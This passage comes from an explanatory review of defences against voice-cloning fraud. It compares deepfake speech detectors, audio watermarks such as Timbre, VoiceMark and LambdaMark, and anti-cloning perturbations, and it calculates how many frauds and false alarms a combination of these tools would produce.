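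The stronger detector and Timbre's reader complemented each other fairly well. The detector's EER exceeded 10% for six distortions and Timbre's for four, with three in common: WavTokenizer, Opus and pitch shifting. Choosing the better of the two for each distortion would have given an average EER of 5.4%, compared with 8.9% for Timbre alone, but real users do not know how a clip has been distorted. Their shared weakness against Opus is also a problem because many internet calling apps use that codec, though some of the test's settings compressed speech far more than calls normally do.

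The main limitation is that Wu and colleagues marked every clip, genuine and fake. A fraudster's generator may add no mark for the watermark reader to recover, and a genuine caller's speech has no "genuine" mark either. Timbre's 8.9% therefore measures how well a mark survives distortion, not how many frauds a phone could catch. If 60% of cloned voices carried no mark, even a perfect watermark reader would miss them.

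The test on a second collection, ASVspoof 2021, also favoured the watermarks. About 85% of its clips had passed through phone lines or other channels before the researchers added the marks, so only the detectors had to cope with damage from those channels. Both watermark readers' EERs of 0% on these clips therefore don't show that a mark survives a phone call.

Perturbation and detection may also share weaknesses. Pal and colleagues note that cloners based on diffusion or neural codecs often have no separate speaker embedding for a perturbation to misdirect. They also cite a benchmark in which fakes from these two kinds of cloner were among the hardest to detect. Combining the two protections may therefore be least effective against these cloners.

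### Detectors that learn to look for the mark

Watermarks can also interfere with a detector's training. If the fake speech in the training data comes from generators that watermark their output, and the genuine speech has no watermark, then the watermark separates the two groups perfectly. The detector can learn to look for the watermark instead of signs of synthesis, much as older detectors learned to measure silence.

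Müller and Debus produced this fault deliberately. They trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019 under identical conditions, except that they added the PerTh watermark to every fake in one detector's training set. The table gives the EERs on test clips with different combinations of marks.

| Test clips | Trained without marks | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
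| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Only genuine speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |

At a fixed threshold, the second detector missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the one trained without marks. When Müller and Debus marked genuine recordings, it flagged 58% of them, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. It also did about nine percentage points worse than the other detector on two other collections that contained no marks. A developer who tested it only on marked fakes would see an EER of 0.7% and have no reason to suspect a fault.

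Two other detector designs, trained in the same way as AASIST, had the same fault. Their EERs were 0.3% and 0.5% on marked fakes, but rose to 20.2% and 21.9% without the marks, and to 80.3% and 67.0% when only the genuine speech carried them.

Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector on 100 genuine English clips, with and without each of several watermarks. It flagged 4% of the unmarked clips as synthetic, compared with 13% of those with PerTh, 10% with SilentCipher, 7% with AudioSeal and 0% with WavMark. With so few clips, the difference between 4% and 7% could easily be chance. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of speech from Chatterbox and two other generators that add PerTh by default.

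The commercial detector still caught nearly all fakes, watermarked or not. It had probably learned many signs of synthesis from its larger training set and treated the watermark as another sign. The practical danger with this product is therefore false alarms on watermarked genuine speech rather than missed clones.

Developers can remove the fault by training on two copies of every clip, one watermarked and one not, so that the watermark no longer indicates a fake. When Müller and Debus did this, the EER on unwatermarked clips fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. Adding the PerTh watermark to genuine speech then changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

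This solution requires software that can add the mark to genuine speech, which anyone can download for PerTh or AudioSeal. Marking genuine speech with SynthID is harder if, as Fletcher claims, nobody can copy its mark onto audio from elsewhere. A developer who trains a detector on speech from ElevenLabs might then have marked fakes but no way to mark the genuine speech. The company could help by supplying unmarked samples. Developers will need such help more as the EU's marking duty increases the share of synthetic speech that carries a mark.

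Watermarks can make a detector less accurate even when they appear equally often on genuine and fake speech, so that the detector can't use them to tell the two apart. In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added marks to clips from In-the-Wild, the collection of speech from online videos. Their detector had an EER of 7.3% on unmarked clips. When three quarters of the clips carried a mark, the EER was 7.5% for AudioSeal, 8.2% for Timbre and 9.9% for WavMark. AudioSeal's effect is too small to matter much in practice.

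Retraining detectors on watermarked speech helped only with the watermarks used in the retraining. On ASVspoof 2021, a set of other watermarking methods raised the original detector's EER from 3.1% to 9.9%. Two detectors that Zhang and colleagues had retrained did slightly worse, at 10.2% and 11.2%. The new set included methods for hiding secret messages in audio, which speech services have little reason to use, so the size of the increase may not be typical. Still, the result suggests that developers would have to retrain for each new watermark. Müller and Debus tested their own solution only with PerTh.

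### Genuine speech with a perturbation

A protective perturbation alters genuine speech, so a detector may misclassify the protected recording as synthetic. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of processing that leave the speaker and the words unchanged.

In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) restored genuine recordings with Sidon, software that rebuilds speech to improve its quality. They tested versions of the open detector DF-Arena 1B that they had trained further on speech with an altered voice quality, such as breathiness. These versions accepted only about 12% of the restored recordings as genuine. After they added restored speech to the training data, the detector accepted 88%.

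They also trained a version to report separately whether software had processed a clip and whether a person had originally spoken it. In a test with 8,000 clips, it confused processed with unprocessed speech only twice, but it labelled 683 of the 2,000 processed genuine clips as fake. Detecting that software has altered a recording is evidently much easier than telling whether a person originally spoke it.

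*Proteus* (2026) describes an automated search for sequences of ordinary processing that mislead Resemble AI's production detector. The 100 sequences that changed the detector's score the most were all applied to genuine speech. Artificial reverberation followed by Opus compression moved one genuine clip's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search looked for the worst cases among only four genuine clips and four fakes, so it does not give a false positive rate, though echoing rooms and compressed calls are common.

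Detectors may react differently to perturbation and restoration, because a perturbation adds to the original sound whereas restoration rebuilds it. If they react to both in the same way, a platform could reject a narrator's protected audiobook as synthetic. The risk is smaller on the phone, because a live voice normally carries no perturbation.

Speaker verification conflicts with perturbation more directly. A perturbation that shifts the speaker embedding to spoil clones, such as the one in *FreeTalk* (2025), can also make the protected recording harder to match to its speaker. *Speaker Privacy and Security in the Big Data Era* (Chen, Lee and colleagues) reports that such perturbations mislead the model used to compute them but are much less effective against other models.

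Many protected recordings would probably still match. In *RVCBench*, the average similarity between recordings protected with SPEC and their originals was above the thresholds used in both studies of purification. Banks would rarely have this problem because they usually record and check customers' live speech. The problem matters more to a service that searches the internet for clones of an actor's voice. If the service compares suspicious clips with the actor's perturbed recordings, it may miss a clone, so the actor should give it clean recordings and keep those private.

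### A perturbation and a mark in one recording

A speaker might want both a perturbation to prevent cloning and a watermark to show where a recording came from, since the watermark cannot prevent cloning. In the *CloneShield* (2025) tests, AudioSeal and Timbre watermarks in the source recordings had a defence success rate of zero, while CloneShield's perturbation reached 100% against the cloner YourTTS.

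*Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (2026) comes closest to testing perturbation and watermarking together. Adding a watermark to anonymised speech, which is altered to hide the speaker's identity, left its privacy and intelligibility largely unchanged. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for perturbation. Anonymisation replaces the characteristics of the voice, whereas a perturbation depends on a precise pattern of small changes that a watermark might disturb.

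The order in which a speaker adds the perturbation and the watermark could matter. SPEC's perturbation has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8 decibels. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, random noise at 5 to 15 decibels raised the EERs of both watermark readers to between 16% and 18%. A watermark added after the perturbation would not be exposed to that disturbance. But some watermarking methods pass the whole recording through a neural codec, which may weaken a perturbation that is already there. An experiment would need to compare both orders to determine which is better.

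An attacker may also remove perturbations and watermarks in one step. Pal and colleagues note that both are vulnerable to neural processing. A criminal who cleans a recording to get a better clone could erase the speaker's watermark without knowing it was there.

### Marks that survive cloning

A watermark in a speaker's recordings would be much more useful if cloning software copied it, because the clone would then be marked even if the criminal used a generator that adds no watermark. The Timbre watermark can carry over to the clone when someone trains a model on marked recordings. Liu and colleagues report that this also works with PaddleSpeech, Voice-Cloning-App and so-vits-svc, three tools available outside the laboratory. However, Wen and colleagues found that the mark disappears in zero-shot cloning.

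*VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for zero-shot cloning. It uses a neural codec that describes speech in eight layers, with the words mainly in the first and the characteristics of the voice in the other seven. The embedder changes only those seven layers. A cloner has to copy the characteristics of the voice, so it should copy the mark too. During training, the researchers shuffled short pieces of the marked audio and replaced others with unmarked speech, to prepare the detector for the changes that cloning causes.

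The reader recovered 96% of the bits from CosyVoice clones, 98% from F5-TTS and 96% from MaskGCT. AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre stayed between 50% and 54%, close to chance. Li and colleagues also compared each recovered message with 100 candidates, one of them correct. The closest candidate was wrong for 7% to 14% of clones. That rate is surprisingly high given how few bits were wrong overall, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in a minority of clips.

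VoiceMark reduces sound quality. Its PESQ score was 2.20, compared with 4.32 for AudioSeal, although 15 listeners rated the marked speech 4.25 out of 5 for similarity to the original. Özer and colleagues showed that the mark also fails against own-voice conversion, so a criminal could remove it by converting the reference recording into the same voice before cloning.

*LambdaMark* addresses voice-cloning models that criminals fine-tune on a speaker's recordings. Its embedder converts each recording into a sequence of lists of numbers that represent the sound's content and character. It adds the same small shift to every list, in a direction that a 32-bit message determines, and then rebuilds the recording. Because all the marked recordings contain the same shift, a model trained on them tends to learn it as part of the voice.

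The researchers fine-tuned three audio generators on 2,500 marked clips from VCTK and tested 100 clips from each generator. They made the same comparison with AudioMarkNet, an earlier watermark for this purpose.

| Generator | Clips in which LambdaMark was found | LambdaMark bits recovered | Clips in which AudioMarkNet was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| SemanticVocoder | 100% | 97% | 0% |
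| AudioLDM2 | 96% | 81% | 0% |

The watermark reader raised no false alarms on clips from models trained on unmarked recordings. But LambdaMark uses SemanticVocoder to rebuild the marked recordings, so its success with that generator is less surprising than it looks in the table. Recovering the message is also less reliable than detecting the mark. Even with 92% of bits correct, only about 7% of 32-bit messages would be completely correct if errors were independent.

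LambdaMark did worse with Spark-TTS, which represents speech as discrete codes. Even with a stronger mark, the watermark reader recovered only 74% of the bits, or about 24 of 32. If the bits read from unmarked speech were random, at least 24 would match a given message in about 0.35% of clips, or about 3,500 false matches in a million calls. Speech from Spark-TTS was also among the hardest to detect in *RVCBench*, so the mark would be less reliable on speech that especially needs a second protection.

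A speaker's watermark could reveal that a voice on a phone call is not live even when the audio is a genuine recording, which a deepfake detector cannot do. A live human voice carries no watermark, so if Del Mastro's phone had found her daughter's mark in the caller's audio, it could have warned her that she was hearing a clone or a recording, even if her daughter really was crying in that recording. This would have required the daughter to mark her recordings in advance, the phone to have the right reader, and the mark to survive both the cloning and the call.

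Marking genuine recordings also conflicts with using watermarks as a sign of synthetic speech. If speakers mark their podcasts and companies mark generated voices, watermark-reading software has to distinguish the two kinds of mark. A detector trained on marked fakes may flag the podcasts as fake. VoiceMark and LambdaMark add a further risk because they rebuild the recording with neural networks, which could lead a detector to classify genuine speech as synthetic. Chen and colleagues ask whether human speech should count as fake after a neural codec has compressed it, and existing detectors classify such speech inconsistently.

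### How many frauds get past a combination

The share of frauds that a detector and a watermark reader both miss is

P(reader misses) · P(detector misses, given that the reader missed).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of cloned-voice frauds carry no watermark, that a watermark reader catches the other 40%, and that a synthetic-speech detector misses 20% of all frauds. If the detector is equally likely to miss marked and unmarked frauds, it misses 20% of the unmarked ones, so 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of all frauds get past both.

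The result changes if the detector does worse on unmarked fakes. The overall miss rate is 20% in every row of this table.

| Unmarked frauds missed by the detector | Marked frauds missed by the detector | All frauds that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 5% | 18% |
| 33.3% | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, the watermark reader catches no additional frauds, because the detector already catches every marked one. A detector as dependent on marks as the one Müller and Debus trained would do far worse. If it missed 80% of unmarked frauds, 48% of all frauds would get past both protections.

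The second row is more realistic than the first because detectors tend to do better on speech from commercial services, which is more often watermarked, than on speech from downloaded models.

Perturbing recordings could make the remaining frauds harder to catch. If it stops mainly criminals with basic tools, a larger share of the remaining clones will come from people who can also remove watermarks and evade detectors. Detection and watermarking would then miss a larger share of frauds, even though the total number had fallen.

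False alarms also add up, since every deepfake detector, as King notes, labels some genuine speech as fake. In the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of which use cloned voices, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls raises 19,998 false alarms. If the watermark reader wrongly flags 0.1%, the two tools' errors are independent, and the phone warns whenever either raises an alarm, the total rises to about 20,978.

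The reader therefore adds 980 false alarms. In the first row of the table, it catches eight frauds that the detector misses, so about one in 124 of the additional alarms is correct. In the second row, it catches only two such frauds, or one in 491, compared with about one in 251 of the detector's own alarms. A second detector that also wrongly flagged 2% of genuine calls would add about 19,600 false alarms if its errors were independent of the first detector's.

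The phone could instead warn only when the detector and the reader agree. That would reduce the false alarms to about 20, but the phone would miss every unmarked fraud and catch only 32 of the 100 clones in the first row or 38 in the second. Agreement would also be weaker evidence of cloning if the detector had learned to look for watermarks, because one forged mark on a genuine voice could trigger both alarms.
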